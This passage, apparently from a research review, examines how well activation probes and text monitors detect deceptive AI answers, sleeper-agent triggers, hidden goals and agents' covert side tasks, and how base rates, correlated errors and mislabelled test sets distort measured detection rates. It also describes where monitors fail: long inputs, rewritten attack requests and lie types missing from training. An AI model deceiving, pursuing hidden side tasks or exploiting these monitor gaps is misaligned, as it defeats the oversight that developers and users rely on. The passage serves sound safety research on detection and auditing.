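Hai and Li tested the formula on the six models whose separations they had measured (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). Their probes classified sentences by the gender, race, religion or age they mentioned. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. They then replaced 70% of the sentences with neutral ones that had random labels. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. They attribute the gap to the small training sets.

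In deception monitoring, the dilution would probably affect only one class. Suppose 30% of deceptive answers leave a trace in the activations, and the rest look exactly like honest ones. The best AUROC is then

αΦ(s/√2) + (1 − α)/2,

which is 0.65 for s = 6. At a strict threshold, the monitor would catch little more than 30% of deceptive answers, however good its direction was.

Dilution also limits what auditors can conclude when they find nothing. A useless probe tested on n examples, half from each class, has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 examples. At the usual 5% significance level, an AUROC must be above roughly 0.555 to count as evidence. Hai and Li calculate that when s is above about 6, the best possible probe reaches that level half the time only if α is at least 5% to 6%. To reach it 80% of the time, α would have to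 be about 9%.

Below this detection threshold, a null result can mean either that the model lacks the concept or that the audit had too little data. If only 1% of sentences carried a marker, the audit would need about 9,000 test sentences for a 50% chance of detecting it. In simulations with a known separation, trained probes succeeded half the time at an α 2 to 2.5 times the value the formula predicts.

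### Why a count of flags misleads

The number of flags is a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is. In the opening example, the monitor raises 10,089 flags for 100 deceptive answers, which overstates deception a hundredfold. If half the answers were deceptive, the same monitor would flag 45.5% of all answers, which slightly understates deception. The count is correct only when false positives equal missed cases, which for this monitor happens when 9.1% of answers are deceptive.

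False positives can make up a large share of a monitor's alarms about AI agents. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined the alarms of mainstream safety monitors in four settings and found that 39% to 58% were for safe behaviour. An estimate of the true number of unsafe cases would have to exclude these false alarms and include the cases that the monitors missed.

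The number of flagged tasks can rise even if behaviour isn't getting worse. If a probe has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, and its errors are independent, lengthening harmless tasks from 250 steps to 500 raises the share with at least one flag from 22% to 39%. An analyst can use known error rates to correct the count, but those rates must be measured on similar traffic and on tasks of similar length.

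### A second check on the flags

Because flags on rare behaviour are mostly false, developers often have a slower and more accurate system, or a person, review them. If the two stages err independently given the true label, a case ends up flagged only if both flag it, so the rates multiply:

TPR = TPR₁·TPR₂ and FPR = FPR₁·FPR₂.

If both stages catch 90% of deceptive answers and flag 1% of honest ones, together they catch 81% of deceptive answers and flag 0.01% of honest ones. In the million answers from the opening example, the reviewer would see 10,089 answers and flag 81 deceptive ones and 100 honest ones. PPV rises from 0.9% to 45%.

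A classifier that reviews only what a probe flags can't recover cases that the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be low enough to flag doubtful cases. Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks works this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system's false-positive rate can't have been much higher than 0.05%, because every false positive is one of those refusals. Used alone, the probe would have refused about 5.5% of traffic, which would have made it unusable.

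Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. This saves computation, but the language model never checks the probe's most confident false positives.

All this arithmetic depends on the two stages making independent errors. Suppose the second stage repeats the first stage's result in a share c of the flagged cases and is independent of it in the rest. Its true and false positive rates across all flagged cases then become c + (1 − c)TPR₂ and c + (1 − c)FPR₂.

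| Share of flags on which the second stage repeats the first (c) | False flags per million answers | PPV after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 199 | 29% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the second stage repeats the first stage's verdict in one case out of ten, most of the improvement is lost. If it always repeats the verdict, it adds nothing. *Agentic Security* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated searches for software vulnerabilities and concludes that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay. It recommends a second stage that uses a model from another provider, a different type of evidence, or a rule-based check.

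A probe and a text classifier may differ enough in their errors for combining them to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that averaging the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. But they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so it mainly reflects attacks that both miss and doesn't show how often both would flag the same harmless request.

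A second stage can also fail by missing too much. Raghav tried stopping an agent only when the probe and a text-based check on the same input both flagged a call. With thresholds strict enough to stop at most one harmless episode in 20, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10. At those thresholds, the text check alone missed most leaks, so requiring agreement discarded some that the probe had caught. Raghav recommends giving the second stage information that the probe didn't have, such as the agent's drafted reply before it takes effect.

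## How reliable have probe-based detectors been in tests?

In the best-known tests, probes had reported detection rates between 43% and 96% at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the probes were meant to detect, the test data and the threshold. For deception, the figures are also uncertain because researchers often can't tell which test cases are deceptive.

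### Detection rates at about 1% false positives

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave differently when a prompt contained a trigger. One probe was the mean difference in a model's activations between two texts, which asked the same question about whether the AI is helpful but answered it "no" in one and "yes" in the other. It predicted from the prompt alone whether the model would switch behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.993. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the switch was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic cautioned that the training that installed the trigger might have made it so.

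Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 3.3 70B deception probe described in the first section on contrasting pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. They reported a true-positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting the threshold alone lowered the true-positive rate to 73.2%.

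McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect whether a conversation is high-stakes, which people can judge from the text. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on about 6,500 conversations from six other collections, including medical notes and chat logs. Their best probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

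Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set thresholds on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. At the resulting threshold, their selected probe caught 91% of short attack requests and flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests.

*Telling FIBS* trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier. The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents in two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After every step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer. The probe's score was the difference between its readings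 for "No" and for "Yes".

| Probe and model | Target | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Deceptive answers | 96% or more as reported, 73% as corrected | 1% |
| McKenzie and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | High-stakes conversations | 43% | 1% |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short requests for cyberattack help | 91% | 0.7% |
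| *Telling FIBS*, Qwen3.5-397B | Agent steps once a side task has begun | 73% | 1% |
| *Telling FIBS*, Kimi K3 | Agent steps once a side task has begun | 64.5% | 1% |
| *Telling FIBS*, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Agent steps once a side task has begun | 46% | 1% |

The last three rows are for SHADE-Arena and the largest model from each of three families. They somewhat overstate how well a probe would do in practice, because each gives the best of four kinds of probe on that model, and an operator would have to choose one before knowing which was best. The best probe for Qwen and Kimi combines activations from six layers and uses both their average and how they vary together across tokens. On Nemotron, that probe caught only 29% of steps, and the best was a simple average of six linear probes. The researchers also set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives, so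 an operator would need perfectly matched data to expect the same rates.

These three rates apply to single steps. Honest Qwen runs in SHADE-Arena averaged about 31 steps, so a 1% rate per step would produce at least one false flag in 27% of them if errors were independent. In BashArena, where honest runs averaged 78 steps, the figure would be 54%. Errors within a run tend to cluster, which lowers both figures, but according to the paper, false positives may still be a problem in realistic use.

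Small models gave much worse results. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best probe caught 14% of side-task steps at a 1% false-positive rate.

### How the rates change with the input

The Gemini probe's false-positive rate was 0.7% on ordinary coding requests and 6.7% on harmless cybersecurity questions, which resemble attacks much more closely. In multi-turn conversations, the probe flagged 11.5% of harmless security discussions and missed 26% of attacks. Every detector that Kramár and colleagues tried missed some requests that had been rewritten to avoid detection.

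Some probes failed even more often on long inputs. A probe that weights tokens by learned importance, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced misses on long attacks to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe avoids most of these misses without that expense by using the short windows of text described in the previous section.

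McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent errors caused by words that signal high or low stakes. The first training conversations they got from GPT-4o relied too heavily on such words, so they had it invent varied situations before writing conversations about them. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise from words such as "minor" or "trivial". These steps should reduce false alarms caused by vocabulary, but they can't remove every such cue. On one set of medical dialogues, probes that rely on the highest-scoring token or passage did almost as well as the best probes. The researchers suggest this may be because particular words determine the stakes in those dialogues.

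A few examples from the intended setting can improve a probe considerably. Adding 32 conversations from the development data raised the average AUROC significantly, and with more of these conversations the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same classification. The synthetic conversations remained useful even when 256 real ones were available.

Deception probes can fail on kinds of lie that are missing from their training data. Ying and colleagues found that earlier probes and their own detected sycophantic lies by Llama-3.3-70B only when the training data included such lies. A probe trained on all their types of falsehood did well on every type. Natarajan and colleagues' universal probe brought a smaller benefit, improving the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108, but they calculated that figure after seeing the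 results.

### Are probes better than monitors that read the text?

A language model can also monitor conversations by reading them. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the best such monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe caught 43% at the same false-positive rate, using about a millionth of the computation.

The results for Gemini are mixed. The selected probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe had fewer false alarms on harmless security questions (6.7% versus 14.1%) and missed fewer long attacks, but it missed almost twice as many attacks that unfolded over several turns. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the language model only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe's output was least certain. The combination had a lower weighted error rate than either detector alone, but the uncertainty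 was wide enough that more data could change the ranking.

*Telling FIBS* provides the strongest evidence that probes can beat text monitors. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on each of the three largest models caught more side-task steps than a monitor using Kimi K3 in both benchmarks. On Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more. In BashArena, the probe that did best on Qwen and Kimi also beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on all three models when both scored the same steps. The probe caught 66% to 92% of side-task steps, while Haiku caught 35% to 51%.

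The probes' lead over the commercial monitors in SHADE-Arena is less clear. When a monitor refused to answer or its provider blocked the request, the researchers counted the step as flagged with the highest possible score. If more than 1% of harmless steps get that score, no threshold can bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, and the monitor's detection rate is counted as zero. This happened to Claude Haiku 5.5 on all three models and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on two. Sol had a usable threshold only on Kimi K3, where it caught 65.1% of side-task steps and the best probe caught 64.5%.

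At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, the ranking depended on the model:

| Monitored model | Best probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 79% | 89% | 85% |

None of the text monitors saw the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which contained the side task. A probe reads the activations of the agent's own model, and these may reflect that prompt. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because steps taken under the same system prompt counted as harmless if they came before the side task began. Still, a probe may do worse when no instruction tells the agent to misbehave.

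### Probes in deployed products

Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on the findings of Kramár and colleagues. Anthropic also uses probes to monitor for cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The security company NeuralTrust says a probe in Claude Opus 5 screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier.

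Operators also choose how many false alarms to accept. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the safety margin of its classifiers so that a request had to look more clearly harmless to get through, accepting that this would block more legitimate requests.

The most informative figure from live use is still the 0.05% refusal rate in the month-long test by Cunningham and colleagues. The test could not establish a detection rate because nobody knows how many attacks got through, so estimates of detection still depend on constructed test sets.

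### Lies that researchers prompted and lies that they trained

Most deception tests use models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared these with 13 models trained to lie about something specific. Each trained model acknowledges a hidden fact or behaviour in its written reasoning and then denies it to the user.

The researchers tested two kinds of probe, including the kind used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and a classifier that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its answers to follow-up questions. On prompted lies, these three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On trained lies, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is the score for guessing. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

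*Telling FIBS* tested its probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the median AUROC of 0.908 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 at the best threshold, well above the earlier probes' results.

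The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, because *Telling FIBS* kept only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning flagged and the honest denials that it didn't, which removes many ambiguous cases. Its probes also did no better than the models' self-reports. The new results are good evidence that trained lies can leave a detectable signal, but weaker evidence that a probe is the best way to read it.

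### Which test cases are deceptive?

To measure a detection rate, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't yet have such examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labeling an example this way requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do, not only whether its statement is false.

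Smith and colleagues describe three ways a label can be wrong. One is that a false answer may be a learned reflex. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, the model may be responding to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

The model may also be playing a role. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and most of the models judged them much less plausible than real system prompts. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats the prompt as fiction may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience.

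Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, ordinary questions rarely got it to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think Gemini may have come to believe this, in which case the claim isn't a lie.

Researchers have several ways around these problems, but each has limits:

- Detecting any statement that the model believes to be false avoids having to establish intent. It still requires knowledge of the model's beliefs and a decision about role-play.
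- Written reasoning can reveal an intention to deceive, but labels based on it miss deception that the model doesn't write down.
- Researchers can train a chosen belief into a model, but they then have to check that the model holds it.
- Behaviour in realistic tasks gives more evidence of what a model believes, but also allows more alternative explanations.

Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple cases could work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test this.

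*Telling FIBS* takes the first approach, and one of its results shows how much a probe's measured detection rate can depend on the label. The researchers trained a model to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but if they were lies, it missed nearly all of them, and its detection rate over equal numbers of denials to the two groups would be 48%.

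Role-play creates a similar dispute. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and some as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. It counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed on these answers, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. This is a serious failure if the monitor is meant to protect users from falsehoods, but less clearly one if it is meant to detect attempts to deceive.

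### What wrong test labels do to the measured rates

Let p and q again be the shares of wrong labels among the cases labelled deceptive and honest, this time in the test set. If the mislabelled cases are otherwise typical of their true class, the measured rates are

measured TPR = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR

measured FPR = (1 − q)·FPR + q·TPR.

If 10% of the cases labeled "deceptive" are actually honest and the other labels are correct, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% will appear to catch 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 86%, of deceptive cases. Most of the apparent misses are honest answers that the detector correctly did not flag.

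Labeling mistakes among the "honest" cases do more damage at strict thresholds. Suppose 2% of these cases are really deceptive and the researcher raises the threshold until the measured false-positive rate is 1%. The measured rate is at least the mislabeled fraction times the true-positive rate, so the true-positive rate can't be above 1%/2%, or 50%, and even a perfect detector would appear to miss half the deceptive cases.

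These mistakes barely change the AUROC. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by the factor 1 − p − q, so a perfect detector would still score 0.99 with q at 2%. Wrong labels could therefore partly explain why McKenzie and colleagues found a high AUROC but a 43% detection rate. They checked some of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found high agreement, but even a small error rate among the low-stakes conversations would be enough to have this effect.

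We can also use this formula to check the labels in a test set. The best probe in *Telling FIBS* had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena. If the label errors were unrelated to the probe's score, even a perfect detector could reach this figure only if p + q were at most 2.6%. So either few labels are wrong, or the probe's scores agree with some of the wrong labels.

A detector looks better than it is when it shares mistakes with the judge that labels its test set. In a hypothetical set of 100 deceptive answers, 60 are evasive and 40 are direct lies, and the judge recognises only the evasive ones as deceptive. A probe that reacts to evasiveness flags 57 of the 60 evasive answers and 4 of the 40 direct lies. Its true detection rate is 61%, but its measured rate is 95% because only the evasive answers are labelled deceptive. The direct lies are labelled honest, so the 36 that the probe misses are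 counted as correct.

Using one model for several jobs makes such mistakes more likely. GPT-4o wrote McKenzie and colleagues' training conversations, helped to filter them and labelled the test data. If GPT-4o misjudges what counts as high-stakes, the probe can learn the same error and the test will count it as correct. In *Telling FIBS*, different models produced most of the training data and the labels for the agents' steps. The researchers audited those labels by asking the same judge model again with the agent's reasoning included, and estimated that 97.3% of SHADE-Arena labels would stay the same. This suggests that random errors were rare, but the judge could have repeated its systematic mistakes.

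Several test sets also leave out difficult cases. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations that GPT-4o gave a middling score or rated with low confidence. In its test on politically sensitive questions, *Telling FIBS* kept only answers that a judge scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for falsehood. Excluding ambiguous cases makes the labels more trustworthy, but a deployed monitor also has to handle such cases, and it will probably make more errors on them.

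### How far to trust the good results

One optimistic reading is that earlier failures came mostly from small, narrow training sets. The probes in *Telling FIBS* improved as the researchers added data, with no clear sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts, and they worked on agent tasks very different from the training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* introduces a probe that is linear, like the eight that failed, but whose training data include true answers that conflict with an instruction. It had the best overall performance and passed every test designed to expose a reliance on the wrong concept.

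A sceptic can reply that each new test has exposed a weakness that earlier ones missed. The same paper includes three such tests. One made the false answer more likely than the true one, one gave the character a false private belief, and one asked for an answer in square brackets but put the correct answer in round ones. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test, and many tracked whether the model was following instructions or how likely the answer was. The new probe passed tests that its own creators designed, knowing in advance which concepts the tests would examine.

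There is good evidence for optimism about probes that detect requests and actions people can judge from a transcript. A probe can be a useful first filter for cyberattack requests or unauthorised steps by an agent if the operator measures its error rates on similar traffic.

The case for scepticism is stronger when a detector is used to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible to use a lie detector as one auditing tool among several. They think it is well out of reach to use one to support a high-confidence claim about beliefs, such as that, with at least 95% probability, a model "does not believe it has goal G". The better results in *Telling FIBS* strengthen the case for using detectors alongside other auditing tools. To support a high-confidence claim about beliefs, an auditor would also need evidence that the detector works on strategic deception that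 arises without prompting or deliberate training, and there are not yet enough confidently labelled examples to provide it.

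## How can rates and relationships measured with a noisy probe be corrected?

An analyst who knows how often a monitor errs can use the share of answers it flags to estimate the share that are deceptive. Similar methods can undo much of the attenuation in relationships measured with a probe's score. The arithmetic is simple, but a small mistake in the information about the errors can leave the corrected figure further from the truth than the raw one.

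### Correcting a flagged share

We saw in the second section that a monitor flags a share p = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·π of answers, where π is the true share. Solving for π gives

π = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it for medical screening tests in 1978.

Suppose a monitor flags 1.5% of answers, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The corrected share is (1.5 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 0.56%. If the false-positive rate is really 1.3%, the corrected share is 0.23%, and if it is above 1.5%, the formula gives a negative number. The true-positive rate matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the corrected share only from 0.56% to 0.63%.

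The analyst therefore needs many honest examples to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. With 1,000 honest examples, and 100 deceptive ones to estimate the true-positive rate, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from below zero to 1.3%. With 10,000 honest examples, it runs from 0.33% to 0.80%.

The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so it also magnifies sampling errors as the two rates get closer. The table assumes 10,000 monitored answers, 10% of them deceptive, and error rates measured on 500 honest and 500 deceptive examples.

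| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | 95% margin around the corrected share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | ±3 points |
| 50% | 10% | ±6 points |
| 30% | 10% | ±12 points |
| 20% | 10% | ±25 points |

If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information about the true share.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge had a true-positive rate of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At these rates, the correction lowers a raw share of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw share of 20% at 20.0%. The correction did not change the paper's conclusions, but without it, a study that depended on the size of the small shares would have been off by more than a factor of two.

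### Adding a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The analyst draws a random sample of the traffic, obtains trusted labels for it, and also runs the monitor on it. The estimate is

π = y + k·(p − p′),

where y is the share of the labelled sample that is really deceptive, p′ is the share of that sample that the monitor flags, p is the share it flags in the rest of the traffic, and k is a weight. If the labelled sample happens to contain more flags than the rest of the traffic, it probably also contains too many deceptive answers, so the formula lowers the estimate. The difference p − p′ averages zero over repeated samples. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed k, even if the monitor is badly biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out.

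The original method sets k to 1, while a later version chooses the k that gives the narrowest interval. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, the best k is close to PPV + NPV − 1, which is also the factor that multiplies a slope, weakening it, when the flag is used as a predictor. In the example above, this factor is 0.34.

We can compare the methods on that example by adding 2,000 randomly chosen answers with trusted labels:

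| Method | 95% margin around 0.56% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the 2,000 labels | ±0.51 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with k = 1 | ±0.45 points |
| The 2,000 labels alone | ±0.33 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best k | ±0.28 points |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the monitor, because its false positives add more noise than its flags add information. With the best k, the 2,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 2,800 labels would without the monitor. These margins are approximate, since a sample of 2,000 would contain only about 11 deceptive answers.

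An operator can estimate the error rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction from examples collected outside the monitored traffic. This is a practical advantage because writing or gathering hundreds of deceptive answers is much easier than finding that many in a random sample of traffic. But the operator must then assume that the monitor's error rates are the same on the collected examples as on the traffic.

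Keeping only a probe's flag and discarding its score can waste information. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's full probabilities, instead of only its top choice, can materially affect the precision of such combined estimates. An analyst using a probe could estimate from the labelled answers how often answers with each score are deceptive, and put those estimates into the formula in place of the flags.

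### Tests on language-model judges

No published study appears to have applied either correction to an activation probe's flags. The closest evidence comes from language models prompted to judge other models' outputs. These judges also give yes-or-no verdicts with some true-positive and false-positive rate, so the same formulas apply.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in theory, in simulations and on real votes. It proved that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference with the best k is as precise as any method can be, and that Rogan-Gladen is less precise than even the k = 1 version unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those with the best k.

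The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Chen and colleagues took three pairings with 414 to 494 votes each and treated a random tenth of the votes as trusted labels. They used these labels and a judge's verdicts to estimate how often people preferred one model, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. For some combinations of judge and pairing, the 90% interval from raw verdicts never contained the true rate. With the best k, the intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan-Gladen intervals.

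However, the usual formula for a proportion would have given an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 labels alone. The correction removed the judges' bias, but their verdicts added little information because their true-positive rates exceeded their false-positive rates by only 14 to 46 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for getting more out of a small number of labels. The method estimates the true share and both error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labelled data. This restriction introduces some bias but reduces variance. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it also estimated separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were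 scarce.

Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates was 9 percentage points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen.

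| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels, best k | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one set of error rates made the estimate worse than no correction, and its interval excluded the true value. Prediction-powered inference got the sign of the difference right but overstated its size. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between the two rates for each model, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims if either gap is small or the gaps differ.

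An operator could easily make the same mistake with a probe. Suppose the probe has a measured false-positive rate of 1% on an old model, and retraining the model raises that rate to 1.3%. If the new model deceives in 0.23% of answers, an operator who corrects with the old error rates would estimate 0.56%. Because a probe reads the monitored model's own activations, its error rates may well change more between versions than those of a judge that reads only text.

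### When the monitor flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check on its quality. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flagged share p is 0, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the error rates are.

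Zero flags can still be informative if the true-positive rate is known and high. With a 90% true-positive rate, zero flags in 100 conversations would suggest that fewer than about 3.3% had a defect. But this check's true-positive rate was indistinguishable from zero, so the operator could learn nothing from the lack of flags about the true share of conversations with a defect.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the check had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check failed a conversation only for crashes and violations of fixed rules, and did not use the notes. A probe monitor with too high a threshold loses information in a similar way. An analyst may be able to recover some of it from the raw scores, but not from the flags alone.

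Zhang and colleagues also warn against mixing units. They measured their detection rate over recurring patterns of defects, but the formula needs a rate per conversation to correct a share of conversations. The figures for the probe in *AgentDecept* have the same problem, because its false-positive rate of 2% per turn could correspond to anywhere from 2% to 40% per 20-turn transcript.

### Dividing by the reliability

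For relationships, the oldest correction is Charles Spearman's, from 1904. Since classical error multiplies a slope by λ and a correlation by √(λ·λ_Y), the analyst divides by the same factors:

true slope = observed slope / λ

true correlation = observed correlation / √(λ·λ_Y).

An analyst can estimate λ from repeated measurements. If two scores for the same answer are X + U₁ and X + U₂, with independent errors of equal variance, their covariance is var(X) and their correlation is λ. Averaging the two scores raises the reliability to 2λ/(1 + λ), so if the scores correlate at 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.67.

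Running a probe twice on the same text would give a λ near 1 and correct almost nothing, because repeated measurements reveal only the errors that change between them. The analyst has to vary whatever counts as noise, for example by having the model give the same answer in several wordings.

Low reliability makes the correction unstable, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. *Measured or Real?* (2026) corrected the correlation between two measures of how an image classifier learns its training examples, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the result was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible for a correlation. In a simulation with 500 units, where the reliability was well estimated, the correction cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) clips impossible values to 1 or −1, but this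 does not reduce the uncertainty that produced them.

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) comes closest to using this correction on a model's internals. It measures how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affects the model, separately on two halves of a text corpus. If the correlation between the two sets of measurements is below 0.3, the paper treats the effect as unresolvable, so it doesn't count a weak correlation between that effect and another property of the heads as evidence that the two are unrelated. It uses the corrected correlations only as a diagnostic.

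*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) scores people's written answers by projecting them onto directions in a space of word meanings, much as a linear probe projects activations. It corrects the scores' correlations with depression and anxiety questionnaires for measurement error in the questionnaires but not in the projections, because correcting with an uncertain reliability estimate could inflate the result. This cautious choice leaves the correlations attenuated by the projections' error.

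### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each score with the average true value among cases with that score, which the second section showed removes the attenuation. To do this in practice, the analyst

1. collects a validation sample in which the true value X is known as well as the score W,
2. regresses X on W and on every other predictor in the planned analysis,
3. uses the result to predict X for all the data, and
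4. regresses the outcome on these predictions and the other predictors.

The "true" values in the first step can be noisy, as long as their errors average zero and are independent of the rest. Standard software treats the predictions as exact, so it reports intervals that are too narrow. In Boe and colleagues' study of potassium and blood pressure, the standard error rose from 0.59 to 0.66 when they accounted for uncertainty in the calibration. They recommend repeating both regressions on at least 1,000 random resamples of the data.

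The correction is exact only for some linear models. For yes-or-no outcomes, Boe and colleagues say the remaining bias is small if the effect is modest, the error is small or the outcome is rare. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) warns that the simpler method of dividing by λ may over-correct when the relationship is strongly curved.

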